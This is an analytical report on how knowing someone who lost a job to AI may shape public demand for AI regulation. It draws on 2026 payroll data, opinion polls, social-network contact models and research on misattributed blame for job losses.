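# How knowing someone who lost a job to AI affects public demand for AI regulation

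## The claim, and where jobs and opinion stand in 2026

Employers have begun to use artificial intelligence (AI) for work that people used to do, and governments are deciding how tightly to regulate it. How strongly the public demands regulation may depend on how people learn what AI is doing to jobs. Most people see aggregate data (economy-wide statistics such as unemployment and job postings) only in the news, if at all. But if a brother-in-law's whole support team loses their jobs, they hear the details from someone they trust. One idea is that people judge AI's effect on work largely from cases like that, and that knowing someone who lost a job to AI makes them want AI regulated.

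In this report, AI displacement means losing a job, or failing to get one, because an employer uses AI to do the work. A person has personal contact with AI displacement if they have experienced it or believe that someone they know has. The definition relies on belief because hardly anyone outside the company can check whether AI was the cause.

The claim breaks into four links:

1. Loss: an employer uses AI for work that a person did, or would have done, and that person loses a job or never gets one.
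2. Blame: someone who knows the worker hears of it and puts it down to AI.
3. Belief: the person who heard now thinks differently about the economy, either about their own prospects in it or about the country's.
4. Demand: that person asks for regulation, in a survey answer or at the ballot box.

Any of these steps can fail. There may be few job losses to hear about. The worker may keep quiet, or a friend who hears may blame a bad quarter or the boss. Even the people closest to a layoff are guessing about its cause. Reuters' *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (2026) describes Jennifer Schalhoub, a 62-year-old freelance writer in New Jersey who had recently lost a job writing advocacy letters to government officials. She suspects that AI had a role but does not know. Hearing about a friend's layoff may not change the listener's beliefs, either because it looks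 like the friend's bad luck or because the listener already expected AI to destroy jobs. And someone who is convinced that AI is destroying jobs may still want retraining money, a tariff or no government action instead of AI regulation.

The probabilities of the steps between a job loss and a demand for regulation multiply. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people lose jobs to AI, that 20 acquaintances hear of each case, and that blame, belief and demand each follow half the time. Then 20,000 people hear, and 20,000 × ½ × ½ × ½ = 2,500 of them ask for regulation. Most people who hear never ask for it, but 2.5 people do for each lost job. The number of people who hear therefore matters as much as the probability of any one step. This calculation overstates the effect a little, because the same person may know several of the workers and some of the 2,500 will have wanted regulation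 already.

### Own prospects and the country's

A friend's layoff could change someone's politics either as a sign that their own job is at risk or as evidence of what is happening across the country. Political scientists call the first kind of concern egotropic (or "pocketbook") and the second sociotropic. Kinder and Kiewiet drew this distinction in *Sociotropic Politics* (1981) to explain why American elections depend so heavily on the national economy, with the president's party gaining House votes in good times and losing them in bad ones.

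In *Economic Discontent and Political Behavior*, Kinder and Kiewiet studied individual voters and found that personal economic grievances hardly influenced votes for Congress from 1956 to 1976. Voters seemed to respond to how they thought the country was doing. Before large surveys of individual voters became available, most observers had assumed that people who were worse off voted against whoever was in charge, according to Lockerbie (2006) in *Economics and Politics*.

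The 1981 distinction between egotropic and sociotropic voting concerned the information people use, not how selfish they are, as the graduate students' notes in Wikisum's *Kinder and Kiewiet* point out. A voter can watch the national economy for entirely selfish reasons, since a recession may eventually reach their own employer. The two words now often describe motives as well, and that use is handier for AI policy. Someone with an egotropic motive judges a policy by their own economic prospects, while someone with a sociotropic motive judges it by how the country or community is doing.

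Knowing someone who was laid off doesn't fit neatly into either category. Kinder and Kiewiet conceded that personal economic experiences are "compelling in ways that vicarious experiences cannot be". *From Partisan Policy to Income to Consumption to Utility to Votes* quotes that line even though it describes the sociotropic view as the consensus. A friend's layoff is a vicarious experience, but a much more personal one than a change in the unemployment rate. But the two motives predict different reactions. If people take a layoff as a warning about their own jobs, it should matter most to those who do similar work, so an accountant would react to another accountant's layoff and a nurse mostly wouldn't. If they take it as evidence about the country as a whole, it should also affect the nurse and retired people, who have no job to lose.

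### Jobs

One of the most detailed records of job losses comes from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for American employers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), an August 2026 update of a study first released a year earlier, uses ADP's data to follow between 3.5 and 5 million workers a month at a fixed set of firms up to June 2026. It sorts occupations into five groups by AI exposure, meaning how far AI could do or change an occupation's tasks, whether or not anyone loses a job.

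They find no sign of widespread displacement across the whole workforce. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment rose by about 6% in the whole sample and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

Workers aged 22 to 25 are the exception. Since November 2022, their employment has fallen by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grown by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed jobs is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest. That shortfall was 15% in data up to July 2025, so the gap is widening. Among more experienced workers, aged 35 to 49, employment in the two most exposed groups grew by about 10%.

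Brynjolfsson and colleagues trace the gap to fewer hires rather than more departures. Young workers became less likely to leave their jobs after 2022, and the drop was no smaller in highly exposed occupations than elsewhere, while hiring rates diverged. They also report suggestive evidence from California of higher layoff rates among college-educated workers in exposed jobs, so departures may yet turn out to play some part. A layoff has a date and often an official reason, but an applicant who sends out a hundred applications and hears nothing back has neither, and can't tell whether AI, interest rates or a stronger candidate was the cause. Most of the loss in this record is therefore the kind that is hardest to blame on a particular cause.

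Whether AI caused the gap is also open. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive. Their own checks show that exposed and unexposed occupations were already drifting apart at times before ChatGPT, especially around the pandemic, and that the gap is wider in ADP's records than in national surveys. When they compare only occupations with similar shares of college graduates, the shortfall for young workers in the most exposed fifth, relative to the least exposed, drops from about 18 percentage points to about 9. Something else may be hurting graduates, or it may be AI itself, since AI is good at the things colleges teach. But the declines cluster in occupations where people use AI to hand over tasks entirely, not in those where they mainly work alongside it, and that pattern is hard to explain by interest rates or remote work.

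The two most exposed groups held about 57% of the jobs of 22-to-25-year-olds in November 2022, so a 21-point shortfall in those groups equals about 12% of that age group's employment. The age group makes up less than a tenth of the sample. Even if AI caused the entire gap, the missing jobs would be little more than 1% of all jobs in the sample.

### Opinion

Fear is much more widespread. Five national polls from the summer and early autumn of 2026 asked different questions. Pew Research Center (2026) asked about the country's jobs over two decades. The polling company Gallup asks workers each August about their own jobs. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports the latest result, Gallup (2026) gives the dates and the sample of 507 workers, and the question wording below comes from Gallup (2023). Reuters and the pollster Ipsos asked about everyone in the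 household. The Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, asked about the speed of AI development, and *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) summarises the results. Only the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center asked about regulation itself, in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

| Poll | Dates in 2026 | Question | Answer | Earlier |
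| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pew Research Center | June 22–28 | Will AI lead to more or fewer US jobs over the next 20 years, or make little difference? | 71% fewer | 64% (August 2024) |
| Saad, for Gallup | August 3–24 | Workers only: are you worried "that your job will become obsolete because of technology"? | 27% worried | 20% (2025), 22% (2023) |
| Reuters, with Ipsos | June 3–8 | Do you worry that AI could put you or someone in your household out of work? | 53% worried | none given |
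| Labow, for AP-NORC | September 24–28 | Is AI in the US developing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace? | 64% too quickly | none given |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | June 16–July 19 | Has the government done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI? | 68% too little | 65% (February–March 2026) |

The level of fear depends heavily on the wording of the question, and people are a good deal more worried about the labour market than about their own jobs. In a February Gallup survey, 18% of workers thought their job was likely to disappear within five years, up from 15% in 2025 (Sanders 2026, for the Associated Press). The August question on obsolescence gets 27%. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026) finds that 41% of employed people worry about losing their job, or some of their hours, to AI, or 53% when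 the rest of the household is included. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) finds that 79% expect AI to reduce the number of US jobs over ten years, up from 73% a year earlier.

The trend is easier to trust than the level. Gallup's seven-point rise comes from a small sample, but four separate series on jobs have moved the same way since their previous readings. General concern about AI rose earlier and then levelled off. McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, show that the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI jumped from 38% in December 2022, just after ChatGPT's release, to 52% in the summer of 2023. That share has barely moved since and is 52% today, while the payroll gap for young workers has widened.

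Opinion and payroll data come closest to matching among people under 30. Their concern about AI rose from 39% in 2024 to 55% in 2026, and the share expecting fewer jobs rose from 61% to 73%, the largest rise of any age group. This is consistent with people learning from classmates who can't find work. But the most pessimistic group that Gallup singles out is aged 45 to 59. In that group, 84% expect fewer jobs, though payroll data show no comparable gap for workers of that age. Some of them are presumably parents of the people not getting hired, which would count as personal contact, but the poll doesn't measure how many.

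The three-point rise in the Annenberg figures on regulation is within sampling error. The survey was large enough to detect bigger changes, such as the rise in opposition to new local data centers from 49% to 61% over the same four months. Support for regulation probably moved less because it was already widespread. That support is not limited to pessimists about AI. In the February–March wave, 83% of those who expected AI's impact to be very negative said the government had done too little, but so did 43% of those who expected it to be very positive. Job loss is also only one of several concerns that could lead people to want regulation. In the summer wave, 58% expected AI to harm employment, while 61% expected it to harm children's safety online and 69% expected it to harm privacy.

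The same survey suggests that most of the present demand for regulation comes from something other than people's worry about their own jobs. In the February–March wave, people aged 30 to 49 were the age group most worried about losing work to AI (44%) and least likely to say that the government had done too little (57%). Among people 65 and over, nearly three-quarters of whom don't work, 8% worried about their own job or hours and 73% said the government had done too little. Age groups differ in many other ways, so this doesn't rule out that a threat to a particular person's job changes that person's mind.

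Seven in ten Americans expect AI to cut the number of jobs, and more than a quarter of workers worry that technology will make their own job obsolete. Payroll data point to a shortfall of at most about one job in a hundred, nearly all of it among people in their early twenties. Both can be true because people are worried about the next 20 years, which payroll data don't cover. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) describes Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota whose first worry about AI is job loss, including his own. He pictures self-driving trucks running day and night on Interstate 35, which he could do without knowing anyone who has lost a job. Personal contact could explain much of the fear only if many people know each person who lost a job, or if people blame AI for many losses it didn't cause.

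## How many people know someone who lost a job to AI

About a quarter of young American adults say they have lost a job to AI or know someone who has. The news site Axios and the polling firm Generation Lab surveyed 1,075 people aged 18 to 34 for the *Youth poll* between July 29 and August 4, 2026. In the survey, 3% said they had lost a job because their employer replaced them with AI, and another 24% said they knew someone who had. A further 61% said they knew no one who had. The remaining 12% gave neither answer, and many of them were presumably unsure.

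A second poll from the same week covers workers of all ages, but only job losses of their own. The sociologist Jeffrey Dixon commissioned the polling company YouGov to survey 1,250 employed adults, and describes the results in Fortune's *ChatGPT said you'd lose your jobs right now* (2026). Asked whether they had lost a job to AI since 2023, for instance because AI had automated their tasks, about 3% said yes and 95% said no.

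The match between the two 3% figures is partly luck. Dixon surveyed only people in work, so everyone who reported a loss had already found another job. Adding the unemployed would raise the share, though not by much. Unemployment was 4.1%, so even if a quarter of the unemployed had lost their jobs to AI, the total would come to about 4%. (That leaves out people who have stopped looking for work.)

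Both figures are also based on very few people, about 38 in Dixon's survey and 32 in the Axios poll. Sampling error is about one percentage point either way, and careless answers could distort the figures as much. If one respondent in a hundred ticked "yes" by mistake, a third of the reported losses would be false.

YouGov had already asked Americans a broader question: whether they or anyone they knew had lost a job, or had their hours or salary cut, because AI took over some or all of the work. People could choose several answers. The table shows percentages from YouGov's *AI and Jobs* (2023, 2,000 respondents), *How Americans feel about AI's role in their careers* (2024, about 1,070 respondents) and *AI and Jobs* (2024, 1,098 respondents).

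| Who was affected | July 2023 | March 2024 | August 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Me | 2% | 3% | 2% |
| A friend | 5% | 4% | 5% |
| A family member | 3% | 3% | 4% |
| A colleague | 2% | 1% | 2% |
| An acquaintance | 4% | 2% | 6% |
| No one | 74% | 77% | 71% |
| Not sure | 13% | not given | 14% |

Subtracting the "no one" and "not sure" answers leaves 13% with some contact in July 2023 and 15% in August 2024, a difference within sampling error. Contact rose from 8% to 13% among people aged 45 to 64 and from 4% to 9% among those 65 and over, possibly because they were hearing from grown children. Among people under 30 it fell from 24% to 19%. The question covers job losses at any time, so the true share should hardly fall. The drop is probably noise in samples of about 250, or people changing their minds about old cases.

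In July 2023, eight months after ChatGPT's release, 24% of people under 30 told YouGov they knew someone who had lost work to AI, nearly as many as in the Axios poll three years later. The two questions differ, and YouGov's also counted cuts in hours and pay. But if the answers tracked real cases, the share should have grown a good deal by 2026. Some of what young adults report is probably suspicion they would have regardless of actual job losses. Cyrus Beschloss, who runs Generation Lab, told Axios that with AI "it's easy to point to one faceless thing as the cause".

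Other polls vary so much that they are hard to use. The *2025 AI Disruption Report* (2025) from Resume Now, which sells a résumé builder, puts the share of workers who know someone displaced by AI at 43%, almost three times YouGov's figure from five months earlier. It is based on a January 2025 survey of just over 1,000 Americans. The share of people who know anyone laid off for any reason would be a useful check. Ipsos asked 1,533 people in or near the labour force that question, about the previous three months, in June 2026 for its *Groundwork Collaborative Survey* (2026), but held the answers back for later release.

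### From lost jobs to contact

How much contact should there be if 3% of people have lost a job to AI? Let p be the share of people displaced and n the number of first-degree ties a person has, meaning people they know directly. If displacement strikes at random, each tie has escaped it with probability 1 − p, and all n of them have escaped with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of knowing at least one displaced person is therefore

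1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each person has 50 ties and 1% of people have been displaced, the chance that none of a person's ties has been displaced is 0.99^50, or about 0.605, so 39.5% of people know at least one case. That share is 4.9% when 0.1% of people are displaced and 78% when 3% are. A tenfold rise in displacement, from 0.1% to 1%, increases the share about eightfold. Tripling displacement again only doubles the share, because many of the new cases are ties of people who already knew of one. Half the population knows someone who was displaced once 1.4% of people have lost jobs.

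The answer depends heavily on n, the number of people each person knows. McCormick, Salganik and Zheng, in *How Many People Do You Know?* (2010), estimated that American adults know 611 people on average, with a median of 472. They based this on how many people 1,370 adults said they knew with particular first names. If one person in a hundred has a certain name and you know six of them, you probably know about 600 people. This applies the contact formula in reverse, using a count to estimate the size of the network.

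But "knowing" someone in that sense means little more than recognising each other and having been in touch in the past two years. Most people would not hear why such an acquaintance left a job. Fifty is a guess at how many people's working lives a person follows at all, and ten is closer to the number of good friends and near relatives. The table shows contact for each network size. The last two columns allow displacement to cluster instead of assuming it is random, as explained below.

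| Share displaced | 10 ties | 50 ties | 600 ties | 50 ties, correlation 0.05 | 50 ties, correlation 0.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 45% | 2% | 1% |
| 1% | 10% | 40% | over 99% | 22% | 10% |
| 3% | 26% | 78% | over 99% | 53% | 28% |
| 10% | 65% | over 99% | over 99% | 92% | 67% |

The share of people who know someone displaced by AI rises much faster if it includes second-degree ties, the people someone knows only through others. Suppose a respondent has 50 friends who together know 1,000 people the respondent doesn't. At p = 0.1%, about 63% of such respondents would have a displaced person among those 1,000. A respondent who counts a friend's cousin as someone they "know" could easily answer yes, which may be one reason polls differ so much.

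### Why the measured figure is so low

The Axios numbers are at the bottom of that table. With p = 3%, 24% knowing someone who was displaced implies only ln(0.76) / ln(0.97), or about 9 ties. Leaving out the 12% who gave neither answer raises this to about 11. In the older YouGov polls, 2% had been displaced themselves and 11% to 15% knew someone else who had, which implies six to eight ties. Americans know hundreds of people, so the polls show much less contact than expected.

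The likely reasons are familiar from research on counting acquaintances. McCormick and colleagues discuss recall error (people forget some of those they know), transmission error (people don't know the relevant fact about an acquaintance) and barrier effects (some groups rarely meet each other). Asking about first names works well because nearly everyone knows an acquaintance's name, but people are much less likely to know whether an acquaintance lost a job to AI.

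YouGov's breakdown by type of tie helps to separate whom people think of when they answer from which job losses they hear about. With a displaced share of 2%, the formula implies that respondents in August 2024 had about three acquaintances (6% named one), two or three friends (5% named one), two relatives and one colleague. People were not thinking only of close friends, since they named acquaintances most often. But people have far more than three acquaintances, so they must either never hear about most acquaintances' cases or hear about them as ordinary layoffs.

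News of a job loss should spread more reliably within a family, yet few people report having a relative who lost a job to AI. If 2% of people have lost a job to AI and a person has six working-age relatives, about 11% of people should have a relative who did. YouGov found 4%. Either relatives don't mention AI when they explain what happened, or 2% is too high. With six relatives, a true share of 0.7% would produce the observed 4%. Self-reports can overstate the share if some people tick the wrong box or blame AI for losses it didn't cause.

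The Axios result would also be much less strange if a lower share of people had lost jobs to AI. If the true share were 1%, then for 24% of people to know someone displaced, each person would need 27 ties, which is a believable number of people to follow closely enough to know. The payroll records described earlier show a shortfall of little more than 1% of jobs, and AI may not have caused all of it. But that is a net figure, so more people could have lost a job to AI and then found another, as all of Dixon's did.

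People also don't blame AI for many of the job losses it contributes to. Verasight's *Few people pin job losses directly on AI* (2025) covers 139 Americans who had lost a job in the previous year. Of these, 13% thought AI had played a part and 14% weren't sure. Friends of those who weren't sure are unlikely to know either. The sample is small, with a margin of error of ten percentage points.

People who know someone who lost a job to AI are likely to be clustered, because displacement falls unevenly across the population and people mostly know others like themselves. Gallup found that former technology workers and people who had worked fully remotely made up a disproportionate share of those laid off. In the payroll data, the missing jobs are overwhelmingly those of people in their early twenties. Having many acquaintances doesn't even this out as much as one might expect. *Segregation in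 Social Networks Based on Acquaintanceship and Trust* (2011), by DiPrete, Gelman, McCormick and colleagues, found that Americans' acquaintances are about as segregated by race, politics, religiosity and other traits as the much smaller set of people they trust.

The beta-binomial model puts a number on this. In place of one displacement rate for everyone's circle, it gives each circle its own rate, drawn from a distribution whose average is still p. A correlation ρ measures how alike the members of a circle are. With a = p(1 − ρ)/ρ and b = (1 − p)(1 − ρ)/ρ, the chance that nobody in a circle of n has been displaced is

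b/(a + b) × (b + 1)/(a + b + 1) × … × (b + n − 1)/(a + b + n − 1).

For p = 3% and ρ = 0.2, a is 0.12 and b is 3.88. For 50 ties, the product is 3.88/4 × 4.88/5 × … × 52.88/53. The fractions get closer to one because each tie who has kept their job makes it more likely that the person's circle is at low risk. This comes to 0.72, so 28% of people would know someone who lost a job to AI, compared with 78% without clustering.

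The average person knows 1.5 displaced people with or without clustering. Among those who know at least one, clustering raises the average from about two to more than five, but it leaves 72% of people knowing none. With clustering, half the population knows a displaced person only when job losses reach about 6%, compared with 1.4% without it.

A correlation of 0.2 alone could account for most of the Axios gap, but it is probably too strong for a whole circle of 50. At that level, learning that one tie was displaced raises the chance for any other tie from 3% to 22%. That might be right for a customer-support team, but it seems much too high for a mix of relatives, neighbours and old classmates, most of whom do different work. At a correlation of 0.05, the chance rises only to about 8%, and 53% of people would know someone displaced, still more than twice the 24% Axios measured. To match the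 Axios figure, people would have to hear of, and blame on AI, a little under a quarter of the cases among their ties.

In the YouGov polls, people who know one case of job loss to AI seem a little more likely than chance to know another. In August 2024 the five "yes" answers added up to 19 points, but only 15% of respondents gave any of them, compared with about 18% expected if the five kinds of contact were independent. Careless respondents who tick several boxes would produce the same pattern. Contact also differed between groups in that poll, at 28% for Hispanic adults and 12% for white adults.

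The share of people who know someone who lost a job to AI is probably low because fewer people have been displaced than the 3% suggests, displaced people are moderately clustered in the same social circles, and many acquaintances never hear of a job loss or never connect it with AI. The polls can't show how much each cause contributes, because pollsters ask only whether someone knows a displaced person. Asking how many they know would help, since clustering leaves a few people knowing many displaced workers, a pattern that unnoticed cases mostly don't produce.

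In the Axios poll, there are eight people who know someone displaced for each person displaced, compared with 20 in the invented example of 1,000 lost jobs. If one in eight of them ends up asking for regulation, as that example guessed, each lost job would lead to one person asking for it instead of 2.5.

### Jobs never offered

All these polls ask about jobs that someone held, but most of the shortfall in the payroll data comes from slower hiring, which leaves far fewer visible cases. When a company lays off a support team of ten, those ten people can tell others about it, and their colleagues saw it happen. If the company instead decides not to hire ten graduates, it may never advertise the posts, so nobody applies or gets turned down. If it advertises the posts and later withdraws them, perhaps several hundred applicants hear nothing back, and none of them can tell whether they would have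 been among the ten hired.

Suppose, for illustration, that AI displaces 1% of people, a fifth through layoffs and the rest because employers never hire them. If people hear about every layoff among their ties but recognise only one in ten of the missed hires, the visible share is 0.2% + 0.08% = 0.28% of people. With 50 ties each, about 13% of people would know of someone displaced by AI, compared with about 40% if all the displacement came through layoffs.

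On the other hand, one withdrawn advertisement could produce hundreds of believed cases, because every applicant who hears nothing back may blame AI. Many young adults expect difficulty finding work. In the Axios poll, 35% said that finding a job today would be very difficult, and another 43% said somewhat difficult. But someone who has never been hired has no lost job to report, and would have to answer no to both the Axios and the Dixon questions.

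Employers can see both job cuts and reduced hiring, though surveys often combine them. King's College London's *One in five Britons think AI will create civil unrest, study finds* reports that 22% of British employers, and 29% of large organisations, have already made roles redundant or reduced hiring because of AI. A firm that left one vacancy unfilled counts the same as a firm that closed a department, so we can learn little from the 22% about how many people know someone who lost a job to AI.

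Staff at job centres are well placed to hear from people who can't get hired. CareerForce's *AI's growing impact on Minnesota job seekers revealed in new survey* (2026) asked staff and partners of the state's job-centre network whether AI had affected their clients' employment or job search in the past three months. In January 2026, 34% said yes, up from 23% in July 2025, but two-thirds still did not report any affected clients. If a typical respondent had dealt with 50 job seekers in that time, 34% would correspond to AI visibly affecting fewer than one client in a hundred. Actual caseloads may be quite different, and some of the partners may not advise job seekers at all.

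## How a lost job comes to be blamed on AI

A friend's layoff can change what someone wants done about AI only if that person thinks AI was the reason, and people can easily explain the same layoff differently. Suppose an insurer dismisses ten people who process claims. The company tells investors that it is automating claims handling. One of the ten tells her sister it was a reorganisation, because that was the word in her dismissal letter. A neighbour who knows only that she is looking for work guesses that the insurer is in trouble or that AI replaced her, depending on what he has been reading. The employer knows most about the decision but has reasons to give a slanted account. The neighbour knows least, but people like him far outnumber the workers who lost their jobs, so their guesses matter a great deal for public opinion.

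In 2026, employers cite AI among their leading reasons for cutting jobs, while about one laid-off worker in a hundred cites it as a leading reason for losing theirs. Much of this gap disappears when the two figures cover the same period and the same kinds of layoff.

### What employers announce

The usual source for employers' reasons is Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a Chicago firm that companies pay to help dismissed staff find new work. Every month it counts the job cuts that US employers have announced, grouped by the reason each employer gave. Its latest figures, released on December 3, show 75,321 cuts in November, up 71% from October (Blumenfeld, 2026, *Challenger Report*). Employers attributed 28% of them to AI and a third to market and economic conditions, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026). *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), from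 the Chinese financial news site CFi.CN, puts the cuts attributed to AI at 20,992 in November, more than 16 times October's number, and 142,393 since January.

The table lists these with earlier counts. The 2025 figures come from Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report* (2025), and those for January to July 2026 from Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026). The row for August to October was calculated by subtraction.

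| Period | Announced cuts | Blamed on AI | AI's share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January–November 2025 | 1,170,821 | 54,694 | 5% |
| January–July 2026 | 477,033 | 112,713 | 24% |
| August–October 2026 | 140,156 | 8,688 | 6% |
| November 2026 | 75,321 | 20,992 | 28% |
| January–November 2026 | 692,510 | 142,393 | 21% |

AI's share of the year's cuts quadrupled partly because other cuts fell, with government cuts dropping by 92%, but the number of cuts blamed on AI also rose by 160%. That number varies widely from month to month because it jumps when a few large companies announce plans for cuts. In December 2025, employers blamed AI for only 142 cuts, based on the full-year total that Human Resources Director reports. AI can't have displaced 150 times as much work in November 2026 as it did eleven months earlier.

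Consumer products was November's largest sector, with 16,807 cuts, and Blumenfeld notes that Procter & Gamble plans to shrink its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. The count can include a plan like that in a single month, although the jobs will disappear over several years, some perhaps through retirement. People cannot yet know someone who lost one of the later jobs. Some of the automation may also be ordinary factory machinery rather than AI.

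The reasons employers give for job cuts can overlap. A company that shuts its support department because software now answers the questions could honestly attribute the layoffs to closing, restructuring or AI. In the first 11 months of 2025, employers attributed 178,531 cuts to closings and 128,255 to restructuring. If AI was behind a tenth of those, the total attributed to AI should have been about 85,000 instead of 54,694.

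Companies have reasons to exaggerate AI's role in job cuts. Shareholders are likely to welcome layoffs more if software is replacing the workers than if customers are leaving. 24/7 Wall St.'s *P&G and Allstate tie job cuts to AI* (2026) presents the cuts to investors as a way to raise margins. A technology company that cuts staff to pay for data centres can also truthfully cite AI, even though AI does none of the departed workers' tasks. Some companies may also cut jobs because they expect AI to do the work later, though it may not be able to. Elena Magrini, an economist at the labour-market data firm Lightcast, told Human Resources Director that replacement of workers "en masse" isn't visible in the labour data.

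Employers also have reasons not to mention AI when they cut jobs. Remaining staff may not want to help introduce tools that cost their colleagues their jobs, and Andy Challenger, the outplacement firm's chief revenue officer, advises executives to check whether AI is damaging engagement. Calling the cuts "restructuring" is safer. Few layoff-reporting laws ask employers about AI, and a company that stops hiring graduates doesn't have to announce anything. The count could therefore overstate AI's role in the layoffs it covers and still miss most of AI's effect on jobs.

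### What laid-off workers say

Gallup's February 2026 survey covered more than 23,000 American workers, of whom 660 were unemployed after their employer eliminated their job, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Tech workers who don’t embrace AI face triple the layoff risk*. When Gallup asked these workers to describe the primary reason in their own words, 1% named AI or automation, according to James and Pendell's *U.S. Workers Continue to Report Downsizing*. Most gave broader reasons such as restructuring, cost cutting or the elimination of their role. Jim Harter, Gallup's chief workplace scientist, said the result that surprised him most was that "they didn't just blame AI."

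One per cent of 660 is about seven people, so the true share could be anywhere from about half a per cent to 2%. The figure covers only people still out of work, and leaves out those who have found another job and applicants whom nobody hired. It probably also understates AI's influence. An answer such as "They eliminated my role" doesn't give the reason, and James and Pendell point out that AI may have influenced decisions that managers explained in other terms. More people say AI played a part when the question mentions it. In the small Verasight survey of people who had lost a job, 13% thought it had.

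The Spokesman-Review contrasts the 1% with Challenger's figure for May 2026, when employers blamed AI for about 40% of the cuts they announced. But four-fifths of Gallup's respondents had lost their jobs in the year before February, when AI's share of announced cuts was around 5%.

Announced cuts are also a small fraction of all layoffs. In March 2026, employers announced 60,620 cuts and blamed AI for 15,341 of them, more than for any other reason, according to Trading Economics' *November US Job Cuts Remain Elevated*. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 1.9 million layoffs and discharges that month, so the cuts blamed on AI were equal to 0.8% of the total. For all of 2025, the equivalent figure is about 0.2%. The comparison is rough because the government's count includes people fired for misconduct and people in short seasonal jobs, who might not describe themselves as laid off. If only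 a quarter of the layoffs and discharges in the government's count resemble the layoffs Gallup asked about, the 2025 announcements would account for about 1% of them, the same as Gallup's figure. AI can be the top reason for announced cuts and still account for a small share of layoffs, so an acquaintance who hears only that it is the top reason will greatly overestimate how often people lose jobs to AI.

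Gallup also found a link between AI use and layoffs that workers rarely mention. Among technology workers, the estimated probability of a layoff was about 6% for those who used AI at least monthly and 18% for those who used it less. The gap remained after Gallup adjusted for age and education. Employers may be keeping the people who get more done with AI, or people with weaker positions in a company may have had less reason to use it. If a colleague with a chatbot now does a laid-off worker's tasks, AI did displace that worker, even though the worker may reasonably blame the boss, the colleague or their own reluctance to learn.

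### When people blamed trade for machines

Pollsters ask whether people know someone who lost a job to AI, but not how respondents decided that AI was the cause. The closest evidence comes from American factories. Since the late 1980s, manufacturing output has nearly doubled while employment has fallen by about 30%. Much of the public blamed trade for the lost jobs. Economists still argue over how much imports contributed, but technology clearly played a large part.

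*(Mis)Attributing the Causes of American Job Loss* (Mutz, 2021) found that, as of 2018, public discourse attributed lost manufacturing jobs mainly to trade. In two experiments, one on a nationally representative probability sample, Mutz varied whether respondents attributed job losses to trade or automation. The attributed cause affected how much people supported international trade, how strong their negative emotions about the losses were, and whether they believed tariffs could bring the jobs back. Even a single job loss attributed to trade rather than automation led white Americans to express a stronger sense of national superiority.

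For personal contact, the individual job loss matters most. Its stated cause changes which policy looks sensible, even though the worker is unemployed whatever the cause. If Mutz's result also holds for AI, a friend's explanation of a layoff could matter as much as the layoff itself.

Wu (2021), in *Misattributed blame*, looked for the same mistake in the 2016 American National Election Studies. She used people's descriptions of their work to match 2,652 of them to detailed occupations. Each occupation had an estimate of how likely computers are to take it over, from 0 (impossible) to 1 (certain). She compared the views of people at higher and lower risk on immigration, free trade agreements and offshoring, controlling for education, party, income, ethnocentrism, nationalism and the amount of import competition in their industry.

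Workers at higher risk from automation were more hostile to immigration and trade. When Wu weights the survey to match the population, going from no risk to certain risk multiplies the odds of a more restrictive answer by about 1.5 on immigration and 1.4 on trade. One step towards the Republicans on the party scale multiplies them by about 1.3 and 1.1. These effects are moderate, and background differences explain part of the raw link. On trade, adding controls lowers the coefficient from 0.67 to 0.31. Wu found no reliable effect on offshoring, which 70% of respondents already wanted the government to discourage.

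People at risk from automation might oppose trade because trade threatens their jobs too, so Wu repeated the analysis on people in jobs that foreign competition barely touches, such as teachers, firefighters and restaurant staff. The association was about as strong or stronger, and it held in five of her six models. This is consistent with misplaced blame. However, a one-time survey can't show that automation risk caused the attitudes, and Wu inferred the blame from policy views. Her most direct evidence about salience is that three of 3,650 answers about the country's most important problem mentioned automation or technology.

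Wu gives several reasons. Politicians talked about trade and immigration far more than machines, and Hillary Clinton was the only major presidential candidate in 2016 to acknowledge automation, with six mentions on her campaign website. A factory that moves abroad makes a better news picture than one that gradually needs fewer people. Tariffs and border walls look like simple remedies, while slowing down useful inventions doesn't. People also like technology, and only 6.9% of Americans in the World Values Survey thought more emphasis on developing it would be a bad thing. Wu and Sun (2025), in *Little to Lose*, found that Chinese factory workers also see themselves as gaining from technological upgrades. Baccini, Ciobanu and Pelc, in *Why Different Economic Shocks Have Different Political Effects*, add that offshoring, unlike automation, benefits an identifiable group of outsiders whom voters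 can resent.

News coverage gives a laid-off worker's acquaintances several possible causes for the job loss. Brutger and Guisinger (2021) sampled reports on General Motors' plant closures, including the one at Lordstown, Ohio. Market forces appeared as a cause in 54% of the reports, the company in 45% and the government in 27%. These shares total 126%, so many reports must have given more than one cause.

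Ladreit (2022), in *Automation and Public Policy Preferences*, found in a survey experiment that Americans who had been displaced from a job leaned towards nationalist policies only when the description of a layoff left out the cause. If people blame foreigners by default when no cause is given, then every company that says "restructuring" when it means AI shifts some of the blame towards trade and immigration.

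In three studies, Baobao Zhang, then a political scientist at MIT, gave people evidence that automation was a much bigger threat to jobs than trade or immigration. Their views on trade and immigration stayed the same, according to Axios' *Automation, immigration and fear* (2019). This seems to contradict Mutz, whose respondents changed their minds about trade. The most likely reason is that Zhang's evidence was about future risks in general, while Mutz gave a cause for jobs already lost. If so, a friend's account of a particular layoff should be more persuasive than a forecast, but nobody has compared the two directly.

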